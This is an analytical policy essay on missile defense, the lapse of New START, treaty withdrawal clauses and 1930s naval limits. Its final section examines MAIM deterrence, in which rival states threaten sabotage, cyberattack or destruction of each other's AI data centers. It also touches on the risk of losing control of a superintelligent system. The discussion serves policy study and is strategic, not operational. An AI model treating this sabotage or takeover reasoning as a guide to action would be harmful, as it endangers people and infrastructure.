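Putin also faced an election on March 18. Brookings' *Putin on the nukes* argues that he aimed the speech mainly at voters because he had little to offer to improve their lives. It is hard to know how much weight to give his explanation of the weapons, because blaming the United States was convenient whether or not the explanation was true.

### No limits since February 2026

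New START expired on February 5, 2026. The day before, Russia's foreign ministry said that the parties were no longer bound by it, according to AFP's *Russia 'no longer bound' by nuclear arms limits* (2026). No treaty now limits how many strategic warheads the United States and Russia deploy.

Russia had proposed that both sides keep to the New START limits for a year after the treaty expired. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), Washington was not interested and said it wanted a better agreement that included China. The United States had given notice in 2001 that it would leave the ABM Treaty because of threats from countries outside it, and it now let the New START limits lapse partly because they did not bind China. An agreement with Russia alone does nothing about China's growing arsenal, so the complaint has some merit, but keeping the limits for another year would not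 have stopped the United States from negotiating with China.

In Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, said the treaty was not extended because the United States wanted to use its "breakaway nuclear capability". He apparently meant the warheads the United States keeps in storage and could put back on its missiles.

The two governments have discussed holding arms control talks. In September, the Kremlin's spokesman said negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On November 19, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps toward limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear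 Risk Reduction* (2026). The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal arms control talks with the United States, with or without China, Kommersant reported.

### From a few interceptors to Golden Dome

Meanwhile, the American defense was no longer aimed only at small states. For many years it stayed about as small as Bolton had told senators it would be. The first interceptors went into Alaskan silos in 2004, and North Korea was the main reason for each later expansion. In a 2019 review, the Pentagon still said that the United States would rely on deterrence against Russian and Chinese ICBMs. But Congress had already loosened the official policy in December 2016, when it removed the word "limited" from the 1999 law's call for a defense against "limited" attack.

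In January 2025, Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a defense against missile attacks from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". The first two terms refer to Russia and China. The program, now called Golden Dome, is the expansion that McNamara warned about in 1967, though it came much later than he expected.

The first stage is more modest than the order. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, said in September 2026 that it would use existing systems and be ready by 2028, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). It would guard against attacks by rogue states and against "decapitation", a surprise attack on the country's leaders. Bush gave the first purpose in 2001. Russia and China are the countries best able to carry out a decapitation attack, so the second purpose is less limited than it sounds, even though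 such an attack might involve only a few missiles.

A second stage, due by 2035, would use newer technology. The Pentagon is also running a competition to develop space-based interceptors, which would hit a missile while its engine is still burning. Article V of the ABM Treaty would have banned them. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) estimates that the United States would need several thousand to tens of thousands of them, depending on the enemy.

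The number is so high because satellites keep moving. At any moment, most are over an ocean or some other country and can't reach the missile in time. Suppose, for illustration, that one interceptor in 500 is close enough at launch. Stopping one missile then takes 500 interceptors, and stopping ten launched together from the same area takes 5,000. If an enemy adds ten more missiles there, the United States has to add another 5,000 interceptors. Missiles whose engines burn for a shorter time require even more, because an interceptor has to start closer to them. The satellites also fall out of orbit and need replacing.

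Lair and colleagues conclude that Russia and China could easily get around such a defense. It would have a better chance against North Korea, which has few missiles. The old argument about third-party threats is therefore still the best one for Golden Dome, though it supports a much smaller system than the one Trump ordered.

Funding may decide the outcome. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system that could carry out the whole order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, while Guetlein estimated $185 billion over ten years for his program. The two estimates probably cover different systems. In September 2026, the Senate majority leader said that Congress was unlikely to approve $18 billion that Trump had requested for the program.

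Russia is responding as though the United States intends to carry out the larger plan. *Cúpula Dourada dos EUA ameaça a estabilidade global* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil, reports Moscow's warning that Golden Dome could set off a catastrophic arms race in space.

### China's buildup

Putin said in 2001 that the other nuclear powers lacked Russia's means of getting past missile defenses. The most important of these powers was China, which had only about 20 ICBMs, few enough for a small American defense to matter. A speaker at an Arms Control Association briefing that December predicted that the withdrawal would damage relations with China in the long run. China's government expressed concern at the time but did little in public.

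For years China built slowly. It replaced old missiles in fixed silos with mobile ones that are harder to find, and it put others on submarines. The Pentagon estimated in 2020 that China had a little over 200 warheads. In 2021 researchers studying satellite images found about 300 new silos in China's northern deserts, and by 2024 the Pentagon's estimate had passed 600 warheads. According to the American threat assessment of 2025, China had 400 ICBMs, about twenty times as many as in 2001.

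China already has enough missiles to beat the existing American defense. Even if an American first strike destroyed nine tenths of its 400 ICBMs, 40 would remain, and the 44 American interceptors could engage only about 11 warheads. If missile defense explains the recent buildup, China must fear the defense the United States will have later. The buildup may instead have other motives, and the obvious ones include a possible war over Taiwan, accurate American conventional weapons that could hit China's missiles, and a wish for an arsenal that suits a great power.

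Trump told Fox News on the morning of the Shenzhen summit that China was "going hot and heavy on building nuclear weapons". He said the Chinese had offered to stop if he gave up 2,000 American weapons, which he found hard to do. China has long avoided formal talks on the grounds that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). This time Xi left out China's usual demand that the two countries make deep cuts before it will negotiate. The omission may be significant, or the statement may just have been short.

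### Did the withdrawal cause an arms race?

On the day the US announced its withdrawal in 2001, Senator Levin predicted "an action-reaction cycle" in offensive and defensive weapons (PBS, 2001). Many arms controllers think he was right. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation has called the end of the treaty "an opening salvo" in the unraveling of arms control.

*The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) makes the most careful case that the withdrawal and the defenses that followed gave Russia and China a powerful incentive to speed up work on weapons that evade or penetrate defenses. The defense works badly, but this matters little because rivals respond to what it might become. A Russian missile takes a decade or more to develop and then serves for decades, so a planner in 2005 had to consider American defenses in 2035. Golden Dome has made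 that concern look reasonable. Putin's explanation in 2018 also fits this argument, and so do the weapons. A country with plenty of ordinary missiles has little reason to build a nuclear-powered cruise missile unless it worries about defenses.

The best evidence against an arms race is the number of warheads, which fell for two decades.

| Treaty | Limit on deployed strategic warheads | Status |
|---|---|---|
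| START I (1991) | 6,000 | Both sides met it by December 2001 |
| START II (1993) | 3,500 | Never took effect |
| SORT (2002) | 2,200 | In force until New START replaced it in 2011 |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 | Ended February 2026 |

The treaties counted warheads differently, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but the trend is clear. The Arms Control Association's *New Russian Weapons Raise Arms Race Fears* notes that the two countries still had similar numbers of deployed strategic weapons under New START when Putin gave his speech in 2018. The withdrawal did not make Russia deploy more warheads in those years.

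This does not settle the question, because the number of weapons might have fallen further if the ABM Treaty had survived. Countries can also compete over the quality of their weapons while the quantity falls. START II would have banned Russia's Sarmat missile because it can carry many warheads, and the dispute over missile defense helped keep START II from entering into force.

Many of the new weapons had other causes, however. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, Avangard's origins go back to Soviet research in the mid-1980s, and a Russian company reportedly revived the project in the mid-1990s, years before the withdrawal. Sarmat was to replace the aging SS-18, whose design bureau ended up in independent Ukraine, so Russia would have needed a new missile anyway if it wanted to keep heavy missiles. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, dates the first reports of Sarmat's development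 to 2011 and notes that it missed its planned deployment date of 2020.

Avangard's history does not fully support either side of the debate. The Soviet Union was working on a glider in the 1980s partly to defeat the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's plan for a defense against Soviet missiles. American defense plans therefore encouraged the project, but while the ABM Treaty was still in force. The Soviet arms industry could also use Reagan's plan to win support for projects it already wanted, and Russian designers could have done the same with Bush's missile defense plan.

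Better evidence would come from Russian and Chinese records of when each program was funded and what officials said in private. If Russia's spending on Avangard or the cruise missile rose sharply in 2002, the withdrawal probably mattered, but if it rose only when oil revenue did, Russia was probably buying what it had long wanted. We can't tell which happened from public speeches, because officials would blame the United States in both cases.

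The United States is replacing its ICBMs, missile submarines and bombers even though Russia has never had a nationwide missile defense, which is some evidence that nuclear powers replace old weapons without facing such a defense. But the United States has not built a nuclear-powered cruise missile or undersea drone. The withdrawal therefore probably explains much more about Russia's unusual weapons than about its ordinary ones.

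The timing is the main difficulty in attributing China's nuclear buildup to the withdrawal. China's arsenal grew fastest almost twenty years after the withdrawal and several years after the United States had stopped adding interceptors in Alaska. China may have reacted slowly because it had less money in 2002 and first had to learn to build better missiles. But after such a long lag, the other motives seem more likely to explain most of the silos.

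Golden Dome could provide a clearer test. If Congress cancels its space-based interceptors and China keeps digging silos at the same pace, missile defense was probably not China's main reason for building them. Russia is harder to judge because its treaty limits ended while the United States was expanding its defense plans, and either change could lead it to put more warheads on its missiles. The most informative test would be a US offer to limit interceptors in exchange for specific cuts. A government that built its new weapons to get past American defenses should be willing to trade some of them.

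## How have other treaties dealt with threats from outside them?

Most arms treaties leave someone out, and the parties then have to decide what to do if an outsider builds the weapons they have given up. Since 2001, governments have left at least three other treaties in ways worth comparing with the American withdrawal. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 2003. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Russian medium-range land-based missiles, in 2019. Five European countries left the Ottawa convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, in 2025 and 2026. The naval powers of the 1930s instead let a party exceed its limits because of an outsider without leaving the treaty.

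| Treaty | What the exit clause required | Outside threat | Formal ground | What the other parties did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM (United States, 2002) | Extraordinary events, six months' notice | Unnamed states and terrorists | The same | Russia called it a mistake but did not contest its legality |
| NPT (North Korea, 2003) | Extraordinary events, three months' notice | None | Hostility of the United States, a party | Never agreed whether the exit was valid |
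| INF (United States, 2019) | Extraordinary events, six months' notice | China's missiles | Russia's violation | Russia left too |
| Ottawa (five countries, 2025–26) | An explanation, six months' notice, no exit during a war | Russia | Danger from Russia, though Finland named no state | Expressed regret |

### The INF Treaty

The INF Treaty of 1987 covered land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month*. China had not joined and had few such missiles at the time.

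Russia complained about countries outside the INF Treaty long before the United States did. Shephard Media's *US withdrawal from INF upsets China* dates the first complaints to the 1990s, when China began fielding mobile short-range missiles. Putin made the argument publicly in Munich in February 2007. He said that North Korea, South Korea, India, Iran, Pakistan and Israel had such missiles, and that only Russia and the United States had to do without them. He did not mention China, although the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Das Ende des INF Vertrags* notes that Russia had concerns about Chinese missiles too. That October, Russia and the United States invited other countries to give up the same weapons, and none did.

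Russia had a good case for leaving the INF Treaty. A missile with a range of 3,000 km fired from China, Iran or Pakistan can hit Russia but not the American mainland, so the treaty's ban on ground-launched missiles of that range disadvantaged Russia more than the United States. The exit clause had the same wording as Article XV of the ABM Treaty, and real missiles near Russia's borders would have met it more easily than the unnamed threats that the Bush administration had cited. Yet Russia never gave notice of withdrawal. It could already aim missiles on ships, aircraft and submarines at the same countries, and its withdrawal would have freed the United States to put ground-launched missiles back in Europe.

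If the American account is right, Russia cheated instead of withdrawing. The US statement of August 2, 2019, reposted in Equipo Nizkor's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty on August 2, 2019* (2019), dates Russian work on a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, to "at least the mid-2000s", which would mean Russia was developing it around the time Putin complained in Munich. A secret violation had one advantage over an open exit, because the United States would keep obeying the treaty. Russia denied the charge, and even if it did cheat, its motive is uncertain, since the missile can threaten Europe as well as Asia.

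On October 20, 2018, Trump said he would leave the INF Treaty. He cited Russia's violation but also argued that the treaty put the United States at a disadvantage against China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019). When Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the formal withdrawal in February 2019, he based it on Russia alone. The American Society of International Law quotes him accusing Russia of a "material breach", the term in general treaty law for a violation serious enough to let the other party suspend or end a treaty. By August, Pompeo was calling Russia "solely responsible", the Arms Control Association reported.

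He had clear reasons to leave China out. China had never agreed to forgo the missiles it was building, and it had been building them for decades, so the United States would have had the same trouble as in 2001 in calling them an extraordinary event. A Russian violation was a definite act by the other party. Citing it also put the blame on Moscow and appealed to European allies, who had reason to fear Russia's missiles and little reason to fear China's. NATO's secretary-general, Jens Stoltenberg, said the alliance "fully supports" the decision, according to Good Morning America's *US withdrawing Cold War nuclear arms control treaty*.

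Still, China probably mattered a good deal. The US Army first sent a launcher for missiles of this range abroad in April 2024, to the Philippines. But Russia's violation was also a real reason to leave. The United States had complained about it for years, and a treaty that one of two parties is breaking does little for the other. Russia could have tested American sincerity by destroying the missiles, which was Pompeo's condition for staying. It did not, and the Arms Control Association found that neither government made a serious effort to save the treaty.

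### The Ottawa convention

The five countries that left the Ottawa convention were much more open about the country outside the treaty that they feared. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on June 27, 2025, Finland on July 10 and Poland on August 20. All five withdrawals have now taken effect, and 162 parties remain, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

Under Article 20 of the convention, a departing country must explain its reasons but need not cite extraordinary events. Lithuania gave the fullest explanation, in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2025). It said that Russia had not joined the convention and had used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine, which had joined. Ukraine's membership had not kept mines off its territory, and Lithuania saw no guarantee that its own would. Latvia, in the United Nations' *Latvia* (2025), cited Russia's invasion of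 Ukraine on February 24, 2022. Estonia wrote of "exceptional circumstances" and called its exit a "limited and proportionate response", according to the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025).

In the United Nations' *Poland* (2025), Poland complained that hostile states could exploit the "military asymmetry" that its own restraint created. It named Russia, which is outside the landmine convention, and Belarus, which is a party to it. Poland condemned Belarus for aggressive behavior but did not accuse it of using mines. In the United Nations' *Finland* (2025), Finland named no country and mentioned only a "deteriorated security policy situation", although Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025) lists it among the countries that cited the military danger from Russia.

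These are better grounds than the United States gave in 2001. Four of the governments named Russia as the country they feared, and Russia had recently invaded a neighbor and used the banned weapon in the invasion. Three of these governments would have had a fair chance of passing even the ABM Treaty's stricter test. But Russia had not attacked any of them, so a strict reader could still say that the danger was only a forecast.

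Under Article 20, unlike the other exit clauses, a country that is in an armed conflict when its six months' notice runs out remains bound until the conflict ends. This rule is meant to stop governments from leaving when they are most tempted to use mines.

President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on June 29, 2025, proposing that Ukraine withdraw from the Mine Ban Convention, according to Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). But under the convention, Ukraine could not complete an exit until its war was over. It instead told the UN that it had suspended the convention from July 17, relying on general treaty law (the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025)). The other parties affirmed in the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025) that the convention does not allow suspension, and Austria, Belgium, Switzerland, Norway and Colombia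 sent the UN formal objections. Ukraine formally remained a party, but Human Rights Watch had already found that it was using mines.

The rule gave Ukraine's neighbors a deadline for leaving. If Russia had attacked on December 26, 2025, the day before Lithuania's withdrawal took effect, the convention would have bound Lithuania until the war ended. A government that might want mines in wartime therefore has to give notice at least six months before a war starts, when war is still only a possibility. Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, called it "remarkably bad faith" to leave as soon as conflict appears on the horizon, according to Mines Action Canada (2025). She is right that the convention was meant to hold in war, but the withdrawal rule also makes it very risky for a worried government to wait.

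It is unclear whether the mines will help. Latvia told the UN that nothing else could replace them. An analysis on ReliefWeb, a UN information service, argued that the exits were more about showing resolve than about adding a new defense. When the defense ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended leaving in March 2025, they said they were "sending a clear message" (the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*), which gives this view some support. Still, Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start making mines (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*), so they seem to want to do more than send a message.

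The remaining parties were unhappy but did little. At least 22 of them expressed concern, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025). In December their annual meeting "noted with regret" that the five had decided to leave, and accepted that the five were exercising their national sovereignty. Abramson reported that New Zealand, also speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, thought this too weak.

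The response was mild partly because the exits did not make the other parties less safe. Latvian mines, for example, do not endanger Brazil. The American exit from the ABM Treaty, by contrast, ended limits on US missile defenses that Russia had bargained for.

Norway also borders Russia and stayed in the convention. Russia's war gave its neighbors a strong reason to reconsider, but they did not all decide the same way. Outside threats also keep some countries from joining. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2025) records that Azerbaijan says it has not joined because of Armenia's military posture, while Armenia has said since 1997 that it will fully take part only if others in its region do.

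### North Korea and the NPT

North Korea did not base its exit from the NPT on a threat from outside the treaty. The NPT requires three months' notice, and North Korea had given notice in 1993 but suspended it one day before it would have taken effect. On January 10, 2003, it announced that it would leave the next day, on the theory that it had only one day of notice left.

North Korea blamed the United States, which was a party to the treaty. Bush had put North Korea in an "axis of evil" the year before, and its government said it was defending itself against American hostility. It also accused the UN's nuclear inspectors of acting on Washington's behalf.

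The other parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty never agreed whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid, and they avoided the question at their meetings. The UN Security Council did little until October 2006, when North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. Five days later the Council imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal, but North Korea refused.

Judged only by the wording of the withdrawal clause, North Korea's reasons were arguably no worse than the American ones in 2001. It named the country it feared and could point to a recent speech. But other governments cared much more about what North Korea would do outside the treaty, and how little they trusted it, than about how well its reasons fitted the clause.

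North Korea's departure also created a serious third-party threat for the NPT's remaining members. South Korea and Japan now face a hostile, nuclear-armed neighbor that does not consider itself a party to the treaty. Either could make a far better case for leaving under the NPT's exit clause than the United States made under Article XV of the ABM Treaty, but both have stayed in and rely on American protection instead.

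### How often was an outsider the formal reason?

Counting the ABM withdrawal, governments gave eight notices of exit in these four cases. Five cited an outside threat as a formal ground: the American notice of 2001 and those of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. An outsider also influenced two more, though neither cited it as a formal ground. The United States had China in mind as well as Russia when it left the INF Treaty, and Finland had Russia in mind when it wrote about a worse security situation. Only North Korea's notice had nothing to do with an outsider.

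Five out of eight overstates how common the argument is, because the Baltic states and Poland acted together. Across the four treaties, an outside threat was a formal ground for withdrawal in two cases and a background reason in another. The sample is also very small, and it leaves out countries like Norway, South Korea and Japan that faced an outside threat and stayed in their treaties.

The cases suggest that a government may be most likely to cite third parties when its treaty partner is complying, which is also when the partner will feel most cheated. In 2019 the United States could accuse the other party of a violation, and it cited that rather than China as its ground for leaving. In 2001 it did not accuse Russia of breaking the ABM Treaty, so threats from third parties were the best ground it had.

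### The London naval treaties

Under Part III of the London Naval Treaty of 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan accepted limits on their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy signed the treaty but stayed out of Part III, so Britain had two nearby navies to worry about. Article 21, reproduced in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, let a party respond as follows:

1. The party judges that an outsider's new warships have "materially affected" its national security.
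2. It tells the other parties how far it needs to exceed its limits, in which types of ship, and why.
3. It may then build the extra ships, without anyone's consent.
4. The other parties may make a proportionate increase in the same types of ship, and all of them consult.

The treaty allowed Britain and the United States 150,000 tons of destroyers each, and Japan 105,500. Suppose France built destroyers and Britain responded by adding 15,000 tons, an increase of 10 percent. The United States could then add 15,000 tons and Japan 10,550. Britain would be better off against France, but its position relative to the United States and Japan would be unchanged.

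This removes most of the temptation to use an outsider as a pretext. If Britain exaggerated the French threat to outbuild Japan, Japan could match Britain's increase. The parties therefore don't have to settle whether the threat is real or "extraordinary", which Article XV left unanswered. The drawback is that one outsider can raise every party's limits. For example, Japan could have built more destroyers because of France's, even though those were hardly a danger to Japan.

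Article 21 did not help with a party that objected to the limits themselves. According to a document on ibiblio, an online archive, Japan wanted equality with Britain and the United States, and it walked out of the talks on a new treaty a few weeks after they began because the others would not accept a "common upper limit". Britain, the United States and France signed the new treaty without Japan in March 1936.

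The treaty, whose text is in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, capped the size of individual ships, with battleships at 35,000 tons, but did not limit the total size of each navy. It also had several provisions for dealing with countries outside it. For example, it limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 if any party to the earlier Washington naval treaty failed to accept the lower figure by April 1937. Japan refused, so the limit rose without anyone having to give notice.

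Under Article 25, if a country outside the treaty authorized, built or bought a ship that broke the limits, any party could exceed them as far as it thought its security required. The party first had to state exactly what it planned and why, then wait three months while the parties tried to keep the increase as small as possible. This was stricter than Article 21, which required only that a party judge itself less safe.

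### Japan's battleships in 1938

The parties soon had to use Article 25. On February 5, 1938, the British, American and French ambassadors asked Japan about its battleships, according to Papers Past's *Text of Notes*. Time reported that the three governments had heard Japan was building 46,000-ton ships. Japan would not disclose its plans. It argued that a country with a weaker navy needs secrecy, as Papers Past's *Navy Strength* reported.

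This was a problem because the Americans could not prove that the ships existed. In *500.A15A5 Construction/127*, a telegram to London, US Secretary of State Hull (1938) admitted that there was no "completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship. He thought Japan's refusal to provide information was enough by itself to affect American security. He would have preferred to rely on Article 26, which dealt with other changes of circumstances, but it allowed a party only to change its announced building program, not to exceed the limits on size. According to the Office of the Historian's *500.A15A5 Construction/133*, he eventually agreed to use Article 25 if the other parties did, and proposed to give Japan's refusal as the reason.

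Britain and the United States gave notice around April 1. *The Times* of London saw a "bare possibility" that Japan would make the step unnecessary during the three-month wait (Papers Past's *Naval Expansion*), but Japan did not even intend to reply, according to the Evening Post's *Japan Not Replying* (1938). France said it would keep to 35,000 tons unless another European power went higher (Papers Past's *Naval Force*).

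The parties then negotiated a new limit, although Hull had not wanted one. Britain did not want ships above 42,500 tons, according to the Waikato Times' *Strength of Navies* (1938), but the Americans wanted larger ones. On June 30 the three governments signed a protocol that set the limit at 45,000 tons.

The treaty's members had been right to suspect Japan, and had even underestimated it. Japan had begun building the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, and the finished ship displaced more than 60,000 tons. If Hull had waited for convincing evidence, he might have waited for years. But it is dangerous to treat an outsider's silence as proof, because many governments keep their weapons secret, and some of them have nothing as threatening as the *Yamato* to hide.

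The procedure preserved quite a lot. The three countries still had a limit on battleships, still told each other what they were building, and had agreed on the increase instead of surprising one another with it. But the procedure did not preserve the 35,000-ton limit and could not restrain Japan. Britain then suspended the treaty on September 3, 1939, the day it went to war with Germany, under a separate article for wartime, according to a note by the U.S. State Department (1939).

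The events of 1938 were also an easy test in one way, because Britain, France and the United States were on good terms and none was likely to use a bigger battleship against the others. The ABM Treaty was a bargain between rivals, so the 1930 treaty is a closer parallel, since Japan and the United States were both bound by Part III and wary of each other.

Even so, the matching rule of 1930 would not have worked for missile defense without a change. A country could offset a rival's extra destroyers by building more of its own, but Russian interceptors would not have helped Russian missiles get past American interceptors. To offset those, Russia would have needed more warheads. If 100 American interceptors could engage 25 warheads, Russia would have needed 25 more in a retaliatory strike. But the Russians feared a first strike that destroyed 90 percent of their arsenal, and to have 25 more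 warheads survive it, they would have needed to deploy 250 more. A bargain allowing those additional warheads might have preserved the ABM Treaty, but it would have given China no protection from the new interceptors and left the United States facing a larger Russian arsenal.

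## What would an agreement to keep AI data centers exposed limit?

No two governments have agreed to leave their AI data centers open to attack. The case for doing so comes from Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a theory of deterrence that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper is about superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which prepares AI training data.

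### Why a rival might attack

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restated the argument in reply to critics. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, perhaps including a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. The rivals could not rely on its promise to use the technology peacefully. If the state lost control of the system, they would be in danger along with everyone else. Both outcomes are bad for the rivals, so they have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

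Rivals also have the means to disrupt an AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja pointed out that the most advanced projects need data centers so large and hot that they can't easily be put underground, that security is lax at most AI companies, and that the best chips come from a few fragile supply chains. A rival could start by covertly interfering with a model's training, move on to open cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, destroy the data centers or their power supply. A government that expects this has less reason to bid for dominance.

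*Superintelligence Strategy* focuses mainly on deterring an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human researchers. The paper predicts that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM relies on the threat to attack a rival's AI project first, rather than to destroy an enemy's cities in retaliation. This makes exposure easier to accept, because the owner risks losing buildings and chips instead of a third of its population. It also makes an attack more likely, because a government might think it could get away with one.

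*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes four kinds of measures that would keep the threat credible and the damage small: communication and verification, better sabotage techniques, placing data centers far from cities, and close observation of rivals' progress. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

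### How protection weakens the threat

Compute is the chips and data centers that train and run AI systems. Its owner can protect it by hardening sites against damage, dispersing it across many sites, or concealing it.

To see how much each one matters, suppose a rival can attack five sites at once and the project divides its compute equally among its sites.

| Project | Sites | Sites the rival knows of | Chance that each attack succeeds | Average share of compute lost |
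|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 5 | 5 | 80% | 80% |
| Hardened | 5 | 5 | 40% | 40% |
| Concealed | 5 | 2 | 80% | 32% |
| Dispersed | 20 | 20 | 80% | 20% |
| Hardened and dispersed | 20 | 20 | 40% | 10% |

Suppose also that the project would take six months with all its compute and slows in proportion to the compute it loses. If the exposed project loses 80 percent at the start, it takes 30 months. The hardened and dispersed project loses 10 percent and takes less than seven months. The example ignores repairs, which would shorten these times, and slow connections between distant sites, which would lengthen the dispersed project's time.

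McNamara's 1967 reasoning about missile defense applies here. To do the same damage to a project spread over 20 sites instead of five, the rival would have to attack all 20, so it would prepare a much larger attack. It might also strike while a bunker is being built, since construction takes a long time and the rival expects to lose its chance once the bunker is finished. In a comment below Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a reader who defended MAIM suggested that a state could threaten to attack a large underground data center during construction.

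Hendrycks and Khoja think that a rival that hardened its AI projects, and ignored both demands for transparency and milder sabotage, would give "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. This is plausible if the rival fears attack only from other AI powers, the states able to develop the most capable AI. If it also fears terrorists or smaller states, it could be hardening its projects against them, so the hardening is much weaker evidence of its intentions toward other AI powers.

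### Who proposes limits, and who only predicts attacks

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates a prediction from a recommendation that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang made alongside it. The prediction is that rivals will threaten each other's AI projects and that these threats will hold the projects back. The recommendation is that governments should make this arrangement more likely and more stable. Only the recommendation gives anyone a reason to limit the hardening of data centers, and following it need not involve a treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM require no new treaties, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement.

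In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) came closer to a formal ban. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks AI development on its present course will probably lead to human extinction. One of their roughly 400 research questions was whether international agreements could increase confidence that nobody was developing AI secretly or in hardened facilities, such as "an international prohibition on putting data centers on submarines or in bunkers". They also cited the ABM Treaty as part of the work that kept nuclear deterrence stable, which makes it the natural model for such a ban.

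But they raised the ban as a question and did not recommend it. They would prefer that countries build the capacity to halt dangerous AI development together, and they rated the risk of war under mutual sabotage as high. They also asked how to expose AI development to sabotage "by the right actors", which they saw as difficult because security has to be strong enough to keep advanced AI from non-state groups but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the projects.

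Wildeford and Delaney mentioned making AI "intentionally vulnerable to attack" as one way to uphold MAIM, without endorsing it. The reader who defended MAIM listed limits that states might accept, such as keeping compute centralized, disclosing its location and not hardening it. Delaney's list for people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence includes remote data centers and forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity, which is strong enough to keep out even the most capable governments. His list for people who prefer the race includes hardening.

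Some RAND researchers want the opposite of an exposure agreement. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States hide, disperse, defend and harden its AI sites, and that it and China promise not to attack each other's AI progress. In his view, guaranteed retaliation kept the Cold War peaceful. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also seek stability through a more resilient AI industry.

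Both camps can find support in the ABM Treaty, which left most cities exposed but allowed some defense of the silos needed for retaliation. MAIM treats a data center like a city, while Mazarr treats it more like a silo. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) gives some support to the silo comparison. It considers attacks on data centers plausible as armed forces come to depend on them, and mentions Cold War target lists of airfields and silos. But the same data center may run the systems an army needs to defend itself and later train a model meant to dominate everyone, and hardening it protects both kinds of work.

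### Would the threat work?

Critics doubt that MAIM would deter anyone even if every data center were exposed to attack. Arnold objects that governments can't see enough of each other's AI progress. They can count chips and data centers, but progress also comes from better algorithms, as American officials learned in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised them with R1, a model that had cost far less than its American competitors. A government might mistake a national cloud-computing project for a bid for dominance and attack it, or overlook a new method and do nothing. More spying would help, but it could also worsen the rivalry, since the same spies could steal the technology.

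Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would reduce the problem. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis had already argued that this reasoning is circular. A rival would accept inspections because of the threat of sabotage, but a state can't threaten to punish a violation that it could detect only with inspections. An agreement could solve this by granting some access in advance, though it still wouldn't reveal a new algorithm.

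The threshold for an attack is also unclear. Wildeford and Delaney compare AI progress to slicing a salami, because no single slice looks worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise thresholds. American generals have never defined which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. But the loss of a power grid is a single event that everyone would notice, whereas a company can hand a little more of its research to AI every month without any one step standing out to its rivals.

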